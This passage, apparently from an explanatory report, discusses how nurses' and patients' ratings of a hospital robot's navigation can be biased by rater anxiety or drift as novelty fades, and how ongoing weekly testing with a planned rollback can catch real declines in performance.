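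Ratings can also depend on raters' attitudes. In the study by Agrawal and colleagues, participants' anxiety about interacting with robots explained 39 per cent of the variation in their sociability ratings but was not clearly linked to their disturbance ratings. With only 24 participants, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that answers to questions about disturbance may depend less on who is asked.

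The ratings can become misleading as the robot's novelty fades. They may fall because early enthusiasm wears off, or rise because people learn to work around the robot's faults. Participants at the symposium that led to the guidelines by Francis and colleagues reported that people unfamiliar with robots tolerated fewer errors than robot researchers, and that the staff who ran robots every day tolerated the most. As people become more tolerant, a robot may also start to drive faster or closer to them. Nurses' ratings could therefore improve while the robot gets worse at passing new patients. The physical measures would help reveal this, particularly if the engineer calculates them separately for people meeting the robot for the first time.

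The engineer will keep testing as long as the robot is in service. A weekly test at the 5 per cent level would produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. A test designed for repeated checking avoids most of these. The hospital should decide in advance how to respond to a real alarm, for example by lowering the robot's speed limit and returning to the previous policy while people review the latest episodes.
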